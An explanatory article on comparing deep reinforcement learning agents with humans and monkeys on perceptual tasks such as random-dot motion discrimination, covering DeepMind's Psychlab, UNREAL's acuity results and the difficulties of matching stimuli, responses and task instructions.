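# Comparing deep reinforcement learning agents with humans and monkeys on the same perceptual tasks

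## What is being compared, and the concepts needed

A deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Some researchers train these agents on perceptual tasks from experimental psychology, give people or monkeys the same tasks, and compare how accuracy and response time change as the tasks get harder.

People, monkeys and agents have all done the random-dot motion task. The subject watches flickering dots on a screen and reports whether a group of them is moving left or right, while the rest jump to random places. The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the coherence, the share of dots that move together. A practised subject rarely makes a mistake at 51.2% coherence, but at 0% there is no right answer because all the dots move randomly.

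### One task, three subjects

Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, trained two rhesus monkeys on this task. The monkey fixes its gaze on a point in the middle of a monitor, two red targets appear on opposite sides of the point, and after an unpredictable delay the dots appear in a circular patch 5 degrees of visual angle across. The monkey can answer at any time by moving its eyes to one of the targets. It gets a drink for a correct answer and nothing for an error, and in some sessions an error also means a longer wait for the next trial. Because the monkey can't be given instructions, it has to learn the task from when it gets a drink.

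The people in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy* (Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, 2005) saw almost the same display and also answered with eye movements. They were young adults, either volunteers from the laboratory or observers paid $15 an hour regardless of their answers. The experimenters told most of them to "respond as quickly as possible given a high level of accuracy" and to aim for about 800 milliseconds on the hardest displays. They heard one tone after a correct answer and two after an error.

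The agents come from Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*. In the simplest version of the task, the agent receives a 55-by-55-pixel image of seven dots 60 times per simulated second, and each time it picks "left", "right" or "wait". It also receives a few numbers, such as a signal that the dots are on and the reward it has just earned, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent gets no instructions or hourly wage, does not feel thirst, and has no eye muscles to move.

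The agents, humans and monkeys all get the same stimulus and the same question, but they differ in how they learn the rule, what they gain by answering well, how long they have practised and what their response time consists of.

### How a deep RL agent works

A simulation runs in steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which, at each step, the environment gives the agent the environment's current state, the agent selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent receives the state as an observation, here the dot images, which may contain only part of it. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into a probability for each action. In a deep RL agent, a neural network with many layers computes the policy. An episode is a run of steps from a beginning to an end, and it can contain one or more trials of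 an experiment.

An untrained agent has no information about which actions bring reward, so it has to try them. The training algorithm then adjusts the connections in the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. For the dot task, the network also needs some memory, since a single still image of dots contains no motion. Wispinski and colleagues feed in the four most recent frames together and add a recurrent layer, a set of units that carry information from one step to the next.

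Most agents also value a reward less the later it comes. The discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 60 steps away is worth 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 0.55. At 0.9, the same reward is worth about 0.002. A smaller factor therefore makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). In the dot task, each extra look at the dots delays the reward and so reduces its value to the agent. The person who builds the agent usually chooses the discount factor, so two agents given the same dots and rewards can differ greatly in how strongly they favor a quick decision.

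### Measuring a perceptual decision

Psychologists divide an experiment into trials, each with one stimulus and one response. In a forced-choice task, the subject must pick one of a fixed set of answers and cannot reply "I don't know". With two alternatives, blind guessing is right half the time, so every subject has the same baseline.

Psychophysics measures how behaviour changes as the experimenter varies a physical property of the stimulus. The psychometric function is the curve that relates accuracy to stimulus strength. *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reproduces a typical one from a 2002 paper by Roitman and Shadlen. In a single session, one monkey's accuracy rose from chance at 0% coherence to perfect at 51.2%, while its mean response time fell from 876 milliseconds for the weakest motion to 350 for the strongest. Researchers usually summarise such a curve by its threshold, the stimulus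 strength at which accuracy reaches a fixed criterion. Roitman and Shadlen set the criterion at 82% correct, which gave this monkey a threshold of 6.3% coherence. Others use 75%, and thresholds based on different criteria are not directly comparable. Some curves never reach 100% accuracy because subjects also lapse, making errors on easy trials for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the stimulus.

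Behaviour on these tasks includes response time as well as accuracy, and the usual explanation of how the two are related is evidence accumulation. The subject adds up noisy samples over time until the total is large enough to trigger a choice. The standard mathematical form is the drift diffusion model, in which the running total is the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left". The total starts at zero and drifts, on average, towards the correct side, but noise makes it fluctuate. The drift is faster when the coherence is higher. When the total reaches one of two bounds, the subject commits to the matching answer.

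```
 +A  |--------------*-------------------  answer "right"
     |             /
     |        /\  /
     |     /\/  \/
  0  |/\  /
     |  \/
     |
     |
     |
 -A  |----------------------------------  answer "left"
      dots appear               time ->
```

The path in the sketch shows one trial. On another trial with the same dots, noise might carry the path to the lower bound, which would be an error. The decision time is the time the path takes to reach a bound. The measured response time also includes non-decision time, which the subject spends seeing the stimulus and moving the eye or hand. The distance between the bounds sets the speed-accuracy trade-off. When the bounds are further apart, the subject takes longer but makes fewer errors, because a brief run of misleading noise is less likely to carry the path to the wrong bound.

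Palmer and colleagues used the simplest version, in which drift is proportional to coherence. With C for the coherence (as a fraction), k for the subject's sensitivity to motion and A for the height of the bound, the model predicts

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2AkC))

mean response time = (A / kC) × tanh(AkC) + non-decision time

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. Across six observers the average values were 0.71 for A, 21 for k and 347 milliseconds for non-decision time. Put those averages into the formulas and the model predicts 87% correct at 6.4% coherence, with a mean response time of about 740 milliseconds. At 51.2% coherence it predicts almost no errors and about 413 milliseconds, most of which is non-decision time. The same imaginary observer has a threshold of 3.7% coherence at the 75% criterion and 5.1% at the 82% criterion.

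The product of A and k appears in both formulas, so accuracy and response time cannot vary independently in the model. This makes it a fairly strict test of whether a subject accumulates evidence in this way. However, Hanks and colleagues point out that the simple version of the model cannot account for the mean response time on error trials or the full spread of response times.

### Psychlab

The monkeys, people and agents above used different equipment in different laboratories. With *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) wanted to test both people and agents in the same laboratory. Their employer, the London AI company DeepMind, had already built DeepMind Lab, a 3D game world for training agents, on the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Psychlab is a psychology testing room inside that world.

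The subject stands on a platform in front of a large simulated monitor. It can look at the monitor, the ground or the sky, and the whole view shifts as its gaze turns, as in any first-person game. The subject starts a trial by looking at a red cross in the centre of the monitor and answers by looking at one of the targets, much as in the monkey experiments. People control their gaze with a mouse. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, an agent received a reward of 1 for each trial it completed correctly and 0 on every other step. They had also tried penalties for errors and small rewards for intermediate events such as looking at the cross, but these made learning slower and less stable. Each episode lasted three minutes (10,800 steps at 60 per second), so faster subjects completed more trials.

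Leibo and colleagues argue that a game score does not show which abilities produced it. Game levels call on several abilities at once and often allow more than one strategy, which makes even human scores hard to interpret. DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* illustrates the problem with a shopper who comes home without one of the items on the list. The shopper may have searched the shelves badly, forgotten the item, or had trouble searching and remembering at the same time. Psychologists have spent about 150 years designing tasks that separate such abilities. Psychlab, a laboratory built inside a game, made it possible to reuse eight of these tasks, including visual search for attention, change detection for short-term memory, and random dots for motion.

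Laboratory tasks also give thresholds in units of the stimulus, whereas a mean reward is meaningful only within the game that produced it. An engineer who needs an agent to tell apart objects of a certain size can therefore see from its threshold whether it is good enough. Psychologists had been modelling perception with neural networks for decades, but most of those models did not take in raw images or operate a monitor and mouse. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a well-known model of object recognition that turns an image into a label and does not represent time, so it could not be tested in an experiment that measures response times.

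The developers checked the platform by reproducing classic human results on it. In one kind of visual search, for example, people took about 50 milliseconds longer for each extra item on the screen, as they do in ordinary laboratories. But the human data in the agent comparisons came from a single expert observer, who was also one of the authors. That is enough to show that the tasks work, but it is a very small sample of people. DeepMind continued to add tasks to the platform, and its *Releases* (2020) list two Psychlab tasks in January 2018, the dot task in June 2018 and new memory tasks as late as December 2020.

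The agent in the comparison was UNREAL, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). Its input was images of 84 by 84 pixels, which it processed with a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the image), and it had a recurrent layer for memory. Its new feature was a set of extra training tasks, such as predicting the next reward from three recent frames, which let it learn even when rewards were rare. On 13 levels of a 3D maze environment, it averaged 87% of a human reference score, compared with 54% for the agent it extended.

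UNREAL's results are now evidence about one design from 2016, though Leibo and colleagues could fairly call the agent state of the art in early 2018. For example, UNREAL never learned the dot task at any coherence, whereas the agents Wispinski and colleagues trained outside Psychlab learned a version of it.

### Three cautions

Leibo and colleagues did not think that a shared room made the tests identical. They attached three cautions to their own platform.

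Subjects differ in how they learn what the task is. People generally get verbal instructions. The agents that Leibo and colleagues wanted to study did not understand language, so they had to learn the task from reward, as monkeys do. The researchers concluded that an agent experiment compares most directly with a monkey experiment. That conclusion applies to the agents they chose and not to agents in general, since their introduction cites others that already obeyed commands like "go find the blue balloon".

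Another is overtraining, which means practice so long that slow learning processes may change how the subject does the task. Training a monkey can take many months, while a typical human experiment lasts about an hour. Over months, perceptual learning can sharpen the senses and habits can form, but an hour leaves little time for either. Deep RL agents also learn slowly. Most of their training algorithms are "model-free", meaning that the agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning how its environment works. Leibo and colleagues liken this more to habit than to a person's quick grasp of a new task. The contrast with people is smaller in some studies, such as that of Palmer and colleagues, whose observers all had experience of psychophysical tasks and did several practice sessions before the main experiment.

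Response times also call for caution. Psychlab measures them in game steps, and the speed of the game is a setting. When a person uses Psychlab, the game runs at 60 steps per second, so a 600-millisecond response takes 36 steps. At 30 steps per second, it would take 18. Leibo and colleagues therefore accept only qualitative comparisons between human and agent response times, which cover the direction, order or shape of effects but not their size.

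They argued for these cautions and did not test them. All three are open to test, and the evidence on each comes below.

### Three aims

How much this matters depends on what the comparison is for. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes two motives for giving AI systems psychological tests. One is to find out what a system can and cannot do, so that people can improve it and use it safely. The other is to learn about cognition, including our own. Ranking agents against people is a further aim, which needs separate treatment because it requires different controls.

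Leibo and colleagues mainly wanted to diagnose what the agent UNREAL could perceive and where it failed, and one of their findings led them to a change that improved its play in a laser-tag game. In a diagnosis, the human result serves as a reference, showing that the display contains enough information to do the task. The most important control is a check that the agent did not fail for an unrelated reason. Voudouris and colleagues recall that dogs once seemed unable to track a hidden object, until researchers noticed that the container used to move it was distracting the dogs. Similarly, an agent that stays at chance on the dot task may be unable to see motion, or it may never have discovered what earns the reward.

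Wispinski and colleagues aimed instead to model a primate. They asked why primates accumulate evidence at all, and trained agents to see whether the same behaviour would emerge from reward and noisy input. This aim is the most demanding. If the agent stands in for a monkey, differences in training, incentives or bodily delays are all rival explanations for any difference in their behaviour. Matching behaviour also needs checking, because quite different processes can produce similar curves of accuracy and speed.

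A ranking requires a common scale and a fair chance for both sides, including enough practice for the human. The mechanism behind the performance doesn't matter. UNREAL's 87% was a ranking result, and it would have meant the same if the agent had played in a completely inhuman way.

A control that helps diagnose an agent's weakness can distort a ranking of agents against humans. UNREAL's input was 84 by 84 pixels, so Leibo and colleagues also tested their human observer at that resolution. The person could still make out smaller shapes than UNREAL could, so the loss must have arisen in the agent and not in the image. In a ranking, the same control would have handicapped the person, who could see more at a higher resolution, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that one could call it unfair.

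## Showing the same stimulus and collecting the same response

The same image file can be a different stimulus for a person and an agent. The agent receives the file as an array of numbers, while the person sees it on a monitor, at some distance, and sharply only near the center of gaze. Their responses differ too, since the person has to move an eye or a hand and the agent may only have to pick an action from a list.

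### From the image file to the eye

An agent's view of an object depends on how many pixels the object covers, while a person's depends on visual angle, the angle the object takes up at the eye. Visual angle changes with viewing distance, so an object 1 centimetre wide covers about 1 degree at 57 centimetres and about 2 degrees at half that distance. Wispinski and colleagues seated their human participants at a viewing distance of 57 centimetres and showed them dots in a patch 5 degrees across. Their agents received a 55-pixel image, which had no visual angle.

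*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a human experiment on line drawings in enough detail for a reader to convert between pixels and degrees of visual angle. Observers sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest 60 centimetres from the monitor, so each pixel covered about 0.024 degrees and each drawing, 256 pixels wide, covered about 6 degrees. The lines were 2.5 pixels thick, or 0.06 degrees. That is several times the finest detail a person with normal sight can make out, so if observers had failed at this task, poor eyesight would have been an unlikely reason.

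Contrast needs a similar conversion. On an uncorrected monitor, equal steps in pixel value do not produce equal steps in light. Funke and colleagues measured their monitor's output with a light meter and corrected it. An agent needs no such correction because it receives the pixel values themselves, including differences that a monitor cannot show. Firestone (2020) notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that some of the tiny image changes that make neural networks misclassify a picture are too small to alter a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display, so a person looking at that display sees the original picture.

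Frame rate affects any stimulus that moves or flashes. A monitor running at 60 frames per second can show an image for 100 milliseconds (six frames) but not for 90. For an agent, the experimenter must also choose the number of steps per frame, since an agent that takes three steps per frame has three chances to respond before the picture changes. Many image-recognition networks have no equivalent of viewing time and just turn an image into an answer. This was true of the networks that Funke and colleagues compared with people, who saw each drawing for 100 milliseconds.

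Human vision is also sharp and coloured at the fovea, the small central part of the retina, but blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edges. A network usually receives an image that is equally sharp everywhere, so an object off to one side can be hard for the person and easy for the network. Psychologists usually control for this by asking people to look at a central mark and showing the stimulus too briefly for an eye movement. Psychlab's red cross controls only where the player's character is looking, and the player's own eyes are still free to move around the game window.

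### The response

Monkeys answer the dot task with their eyes and people in Psychlab answer with a mouse, so the human response times include the time spent moving the mouse. Some of Wispinski and colleagues' agents only selected an answer, but others had to move the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm until its fingertip reached a target, which is closer to what their human participants did with a finger.

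Using a response device also takes skill. Leibo and colleagues say that Psychlab's mouse controls feel natural, "at least for subjects with experience playing such videogames", so a novice's errors could come from using the mouse. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* raises the same concern about a simulated world in which agents attempt tasks from animal psychology. Researchers had assumed that people would find these tasks easy, but the controls, the speed required or the look of the objects might make them harder than the physical originals. The remedy is to test people in the simulation itself.

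An agent's interface can give it advantages over human players even when their reaction times are similar. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes the agents that OpenAI built for the team video game Dota 2. The agents received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, whereas a human player has to click on the units one by one. They also issued commands by naming an ability and a target, without having to aim a mouse. Their reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook thought that some of their well-timed moves looked impossible for humans.

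The form of the answer can matter as much as the device. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied sound clips that a speech-recognition program transcribes correctly but that people hear as noise. In an earlier study, no listener could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone made clips by the same method and asked easier questions in five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online. Listeners could tell a clip from the same clip played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase and solve simple sums posed in the clips, so they had understood more than the transcription test could show. The dot task largely avoids this problem because every subject chooses between the same two answers.

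### Acuity and contrast in Psychlab

Leibo and colleagues' acuity experiment shows the value and limits of matching resolution. Visual acuity is the ability to make out small things. A standard test uses the Landolt C, a ring with a gap in it, and the subject reports which way the gap faces. Leibo and colleagues displayed these rings in a range of sizes on Psychlab's simulated monitor and trained UNREAL to identify the gap's direction. Their one human observer did the task at both 640 by 640 and 84 by 84 pixels, while UNREAL did it only at 84 by 84.

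The software adjusted the difficulty with an adaptive staircase. Each trial was equally likely to come from the subject's current level, the next harder level, or a random level up to the current one. A subject who scored at least 75% on the harder level moved up, and one who scored below 50% on the current level moved down, so both the person and the agent did most of their trials near their own limits.

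Accuracy rose with the size of the ring along an S-shaped curve for both the person and UNREAL. The person did best at 640 by 640 pixels, but also beat UNREAL at 84 by 84. UNREAL was therefore not using all the information in the pixels, and its acuity was limited by more than the resolution of the image.

Leibo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the information is lost inside the network. To save computation, UNREAL's convolutional layers subsample, so each passes on values for only some positions in the image. A gap one or two pixels wide could then blend into the ring around it. One could test this by retraining the agent with less subsampling and checking whether its acuity improves.

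They also varied the contrast of the rings. At moderate contrasts UNREAL was less accurate than the person at either resolution, but at the lowest contrasts it was more accurate. Leibo and colleagues conclude in their discussion that contrast affected the two in a similar manner, which is hard to reconcile with their results, where the curves differ in kind. They do not explain UNREAL's advantage with faint rings. The display may be part of the reason, because the agent receives even a faint grey ring on a grey background as an exact numerical difference, while the person depends on the monitor and the eye to preserve that difference. They report the monitor's model and a viewing distance of roughly 30 centimetres, but no correction of the monitor's light output. The result at low contrast is therefore weaker evidence about visual processing than the result on acuity.

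Leibo and colleagues report another flaw in the experiment. In the version of Psychlab they used, the game window grew with the resolution, so the person saw a much larger picture at 640 by 640 than at 84 by 84. The person's improvement at the higher resolution could have come from the extra pixels, the larger visual angle or both. The comparison with UNREAL at 84 by 84 is safer, because the window's size could not have given the person any information about the gap that was missing from the image. The public release of Psychlab lets experimenters set window size and resolution separately.

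### Larger targets and an artificial fovea

Leibo and colleagues then tested whether an object's size also affects how fast UNREAL learns about it. In a pointing task, the agent looked at a central mark, a letter E appeared in one of two places, and the agent earned a reward by turning its gaze to the letter. UNREAL needed less practice to reach perfect performance when the letter was large.

Their proposed explanation is weight sharing, the use of the same filters at every position in the image. During training, the algorithm calculates a correction to each filter at every position, then changes the filter by the sum of those corrections. A larger target covers more positions, so more corrections add up and the filter changes faster. If every position contributed equally, a letter twice as wide and twice as high would produce four times the correction. In a brain, each neuron presumably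 adjusts to signals from its own part of the visual field. If the explanation is right, any agent that has a convolutional network and updates it in time with the simulation should learn faster about large objects.

A second version of the task showed that object size can affect what the agent ends up doing as well as how fast it learns. Two objects appeared together, and looking at the left one earned 2 points while looking at the right one earned 1. When they were the same size, UNREAL tended to learn to choose the left one. When the right one was larger, it tended to settle on the right one, which earned half as much. An experimenter who saw only the final behaviour might conclude that the agent could not tell the objects apart or did not respond to the difference in reward.

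Leibo and colleagues say that size does not affect people in this way, but they present pointing results only for UNREAL. They also did not train a network without weight sharing for comparison. The size effect is well supported for UNREAL, and it suggests another possible reason for the agent's poor acuity. Small rings would produce small corrections, so UNREAL may have learned less about them, regardless of what its layers had discarded.

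If UNREAL learns faster about things that look large, enlarging the middle of the image should help in any game where the important objects are usually in the middle. Leibo and colleagues therefore built a simple artificial fovea that keeps a fixed set of rows and columns of pixels, closely spaced near the centre and further apart towards the edges. They rendered the game at 168 by 168 pixels and used the fovea to reduce it to 84 by 84. The network stayed the same and ran no slower, but an object in the centre could now cover up to twice as many pixels in each direction.

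Leibo and colleagues tested the fovea on DeepMind Lab's eight laser-tag levels, in which a player aims by centring an opponent in view. UNREAL did better with the fovea on all of them. This is good evidence that the fovea is useful, because other people had designed the levels for other purposes. The fovea makes central objects larger, which should speed up learning, and shows them in finer detail, which should help an agent with poor acuity. Leibo and colleagues did not separate these two effects, so it is less clear why the fovea works. They call it a crude approximation of a human fovea because it has no equivalent of the eye's two types of light-sensitive cell and its sharpness falls off more slowly away from the centre.

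### The recognition gap

UNREAL's acuity was still worse than the person's when both had to use the same pixels. Another reported difference between people and machines disappeared in a fairer test. The original study used networks that classify photographs, not agents that act and earn rewards, but the problem with its design could arise in any comparison.

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest piece of a photograph that people could still recognise. They repeatedly cropped a picture or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. One small reduction could make a version that most people recognised unrecognisable to most of them. The size of this sharp drop is the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognise the last good version and 20% recognise the next one down,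 the gap is 0.7.

The average gap for people was 0.71. When Ullman and colleagues gave computer vision models the same crops, the gap was 0.14. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked and that are critical for recognition.

Funke and colleagues noticed that the crops came from a search designed around people, which hadn't tested where the models' own recognition broke down. They ran the search again with a network in place of the participants. The network was BagNet-33, a classifier that can process pieces of an image as small as 33 by 33 pixels. If it gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.5, the search tried crops with sides 20% shorter and a version at 20% lower resolution, and kept whichever the network classified best. The search stopped when every further reduction brought the probability below 0.5. For a picture of a pair of glasses,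 the last step lowered the probability from 0.9999 to 0.0002.

| Study | Subject tested | Whose recognition guided the search | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman and colleagues | People | People's | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| Ullman and colleagues | Computer vision models | People's | 0.14 ± 0.24 |
| Funke and colleagues | BagNet-33 | BagNet-33's | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

Funke and colleagues also measured the gap conservatively by subtracting the network's score on the best of the failed crops, whereas Ullman and colleagues had used the worst. They also found a large gap when they tested 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images.

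The figure of 0.99 is based on very few pictures, however. Funke and colleagues started with ten of the original images but dropped one, of an eye, because ImageNet had no suitable class for it. BagNet-33 recognised only three of the other nine well enough at full size for the search to begin, whereas about 60% of the ImageNet photographs qualified. The human gap is also a difference between shares of people, while the network's is a difference between probabilities from a single classifier. Such classifiers tend to be overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, which could make the drop look steeper than it would across many different networks. We therefore can't conclude from 0.99 and 0.71 that machines have the larger gap.

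Funke and colleagues changed the network as well as the crops. They used BagNet-33, which Ullman and colleagues had not tested, and some of the increase from 0.14 may be due to that. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the broad claim that only human recognition collapses in this way. The narrower difference that remains is that people and the network need different pieces of the picture. Firestone considers this less important than a difference in the kind of process, and compares it to a child preferring stickers to money. Someone who wants a machine to recognise partly hidden objects as people do might reasonably disagree.

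### Whose limits should apply?

Ullman and colleagues gave people and machines identical images, which many researchers would call the fair procedure. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends that people and algorithms complete the same individual trials wherever possible. Firestone thinks that a fair test sometimes needs different stimuli. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies' clumsiness, for example, can hide what they know about falling objects. They drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something.

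Showing people and networks identical crops tests whether a network can recognise what people recognise, and it often cannot. To test whether recognition collapses as suddenly in both, an experimenter can choose crops separately for each subject. Ullman and colleagues made this second comparison with identical crops, which may miss the range in which a network's accuracy changes. Difficulty levels taken from a human study may miss an agent's range in the same way. Psychlab's staircase avoids this by finding each subject's own range.

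Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that no comparison of people and AI in a game can be completely fair, because a system that met every condition for fairness would have to be human, or very nearly so, in its body, mind and social life. This is a strong objection to using a game to decide whether an AI has human-level intelligence, but a much weaker one to a narrow finding such as UNREAL's poor acuity, which requires only that the person and the agent were given the same pixels.

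Whether to restrict the person's input therefore depends on the aim of the study. In a diagnosis, the person should get the agent's input, but it is worth testing the person at full resolution too. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the input format lowers the person's score, provided that the picture stays the same size. Leibo and colleagues could not easily run the missing fourth condition, UNREAL at high resolution. They would at least have had to resize its filters, which might have made it too slow or stopped it from working.

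When an agent is ranked against humans, restricting it makes sense only if the claim is about one particular ability. Canaan and colleagues discuss AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat two professional players while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map as a person does, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. A single match with an altered agent cannot show that the camera caused the loss. Still, the restriction made sense if DeepMind wanted to claim that AlphaStar had better strategy, whereas the wide view was a legitimate advantage if the aim was only to win.

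An agent that serves as a model of a primate should have the primate's visual limits. Firestone describes an experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who altered photographs to fool networks that received their images through a model of the human retina. When they altered a photograph of a cat so that the networks classified it as a dog, it also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly. Part of what had seemed a deep difference between human and machine vision came from the eye. Modellers could likewise give agents a fovea, blur or visual noise. They should base the strength of each on measurements of real eyes, because if they adjust it until the agent's results match the monkey's, the match is no longer evidence for the model.

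## Conveying the task by words or by reward

Subjects shown the same dots and the same two targets still have to find out what the experimenter wants. A person can learn this from one sentence, such as "Decide whether most of the dots are moving left or right, and look at the target on that side." The sentence gives the goal (judging the direction correctly), the relevant feature (motion) and the response rule (look at the target on the same side). It also implies that the person can ignore everything else, such as the brightness of the dots or the answer to the previous trial. A monkey or a deep RL agent has to work all of this out from which actions led to reward.

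### What reward leaves open

A reward shows that an answer was right but not why, so two different rules can earn the same reward throughout training. For example, if two agents are trained on displays in which all seven dots move the same way, one could learn to follow the majority and the other only the dot nearest the centre.

| Trial | Dots moving right | Dots moving left | Centre dot | Agent that follows the majority | Agent that follows the centre dot |
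|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7 | 0 | Right | Right, reward 1 | Right, reward 1 |
| Training | 0 | 7 | Left | Left, reward 1 | Left, reward 1 |
| New | 5 | 2 | Left | Right, reward 1 | Left, reward 0 |

The rewards in training did not distinguish these agents. At 51.2% coherence, the second agent would score about 76%, because the centre dot always moves in the correct direction when it is one of the coherent dots and does so half the time when it isn't. An experimenter who saw only that score might conclude that the agent had poor motion vision, when it had learned a rule that the training allowed. A person whose instructions referred to "most of the dots" would have had no reason to adopt that rule.

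Wispinski and colleagues trained some agents only on noiseless motion, with every dot moving the same way. On average, these agents did not exceed 80.3% correct, the highest score possible from a single step of motion, whereas agents trained on noisy dots did. One step of noiseless motion is enough to determine the answer, and waiting delays the reward, so the first group had nothing to gain during training from collecting more evidence. The experimenters never told either group to accumulate evidence, but their choice of training trials determined whether it was worth learning to do so.

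Rare exceptions are especially hard to convey by reward. Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, propose a game in which people and reinforcement learning agents have to discover a hidden rule. The player moves coloured blocks from a row of 20 positions into a bucket at either end, and finds out only whether each move is allowed. One of their sample rules lets any block go into any bucket, unless there is a red block in the seventh position. That block must be the third to leave the row and must go into the right-hand bucket. A person could read this rule in a few seconds, but a player who has only the reward to go on and assumes that every move is allowed will earn full reward until such a block turns up. With five to ten blocks in a row and four equally common colours, that would happen in roughly one row in eleven.

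### Shaping and the staircase

A subject also has to earn a reward before it can learn anything from it. In Psychlab's dot task, an untrained agent must happen to look at the red cross and then happen to look at one of the targets, and even then it gets a reward only half the time. Animal trainers deal with this problem by shaping, which means teaching a task through a series of easier, rewarded steps. Leibo and colleagues list the four stages that Kenneth Britten and colleagues used in 1992 to teach macaques the dot task:

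1. The monkey looks at the fixation point.
2. It moves its eyes to a single target.
3. It moves its eyes to a single target while random dots are on the screen.
4. It chooses between targets according to the direction of the coherent dots.

Only the last stage involves a perceptual decision. By then the monkey knows how to start a trial and answer, so it only has to learn that the motion determines which target is rewarded.

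Psychlab's adaptive staircase makes trials harder as the subject improves. It finds the right difficulty for a person who understands the task, but for an agent it also acts as a training curriculum. Every episode starts at the easiest level, and an untrained agent rarely gets past it because it completes few trials and answers them randomly. As the agent learns each level, it starts to see the next. The staircase keeps mixing in easier trials, which stops the network from losing old skills as it learns new ones.

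But the staircase changes only the stimulus. Even the easiest dot trial requires the agent to look at the cross, use the motion and look at the correct target, so the agent begins at the equivalent of Britten's fourth stage, with strong motion. Leibo and colleagues also tried, without success, rewarding the agent for looking at the cross. This was closer to shaping, but they added the rewards to the full task instead of teaching the first step separately.

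### UNREAL's three failures

UNREAL performed at chance at every level of difficulty on three Psychlab tasks: the dot task, change detection and multiple object tracking. In change detection, the subject sees an array of coloured shapes, waits, sees a second array and reports whether anything has changed. In multiple object tracking, some of several identical circles briefly change colour, then all the circles move around the screen, and at the end the subject reports whether a particular circle was one of those that changed colour. Most people can track four or five circles.

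Leibo and colleagues suggested that UNREAL might learn the dot task if it were trained in stages like Britten's. They also counted all three failures as evidence that UNREAL has difficulty learning to combine information over time, despite its recurrent layer. But if the agent never discovered what the dot task was, its score is weak evidence of whether it could have combined the information.

UNREAL learned visual search almost perfectly, and it was about as good as the human observer at telling a circular pattern of dots from a random one. Both tasks start with the same red cross, and the agent answers both by turning its gaze, so the trial procedure alone can't explain why it failed the other three tasks. In all three of those, no single image contains the answer, but it is still unclear whether UNREAL lacked an ability or never learned that using it would earn more reward. Research on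 language models faces the same problem. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, cite work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

Later agents have done much better at change detection. In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) trained several agent designs on a Psychlab version of the task and tested them with new colours and delays. The agents' average rewards per episode were as follows.

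| Subject | Training version | New colours, intermediate delays | New colours, longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent with a recurrent layer | 26.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| The same agent with an extra prediction task | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| Full agent, which also had a separate memory store | 49.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| Human | 47.6 | 48.8 | 46.8 |

Random actions earned nothing, so the agent with only a recurrent layer must have learned how to complete a trial. But it earned only a little more than half the human score, about what it would have earned by completing every trial and guessing. It had apparently learned the procedure from reward without learning to make the comparison.

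Adding the prediction task to training raised the agent's score to the human level on the training version, with the same trials and reward. In this task, the network had to use the contents of its recurrent layer to pick out what it would see a few steps later from among images from other moments. A recurrent layer could therefore hold the necessary information, but the agent had not learned to use it from reward alone. UNREAL may have had the same problem, but this is uncertain because Faulkner and colleagues used a different visual network and training method, and UNREAL already had extra training tasks of its own.

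Each agent's training score is the average of its best ten consecutive episodes, while the human score is an average of five episodes, so these scores don't show that the best agents beat people. With new colours and delays, every agent scored lower than the human.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives results for more agents on sequential comparison, Psychlab's other name for change detection. An agent called Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, scored 44.3 after 100 million steps. Two other agents ended up at 30.0, and a third, IMPALA, still scored 0.0 after a billion steps and reached 29.6 only after 10 billion. The scores near 30 suggest that these three agents, too, learned to complete the trials and then guessed, although this is hard to confirm without a human score.

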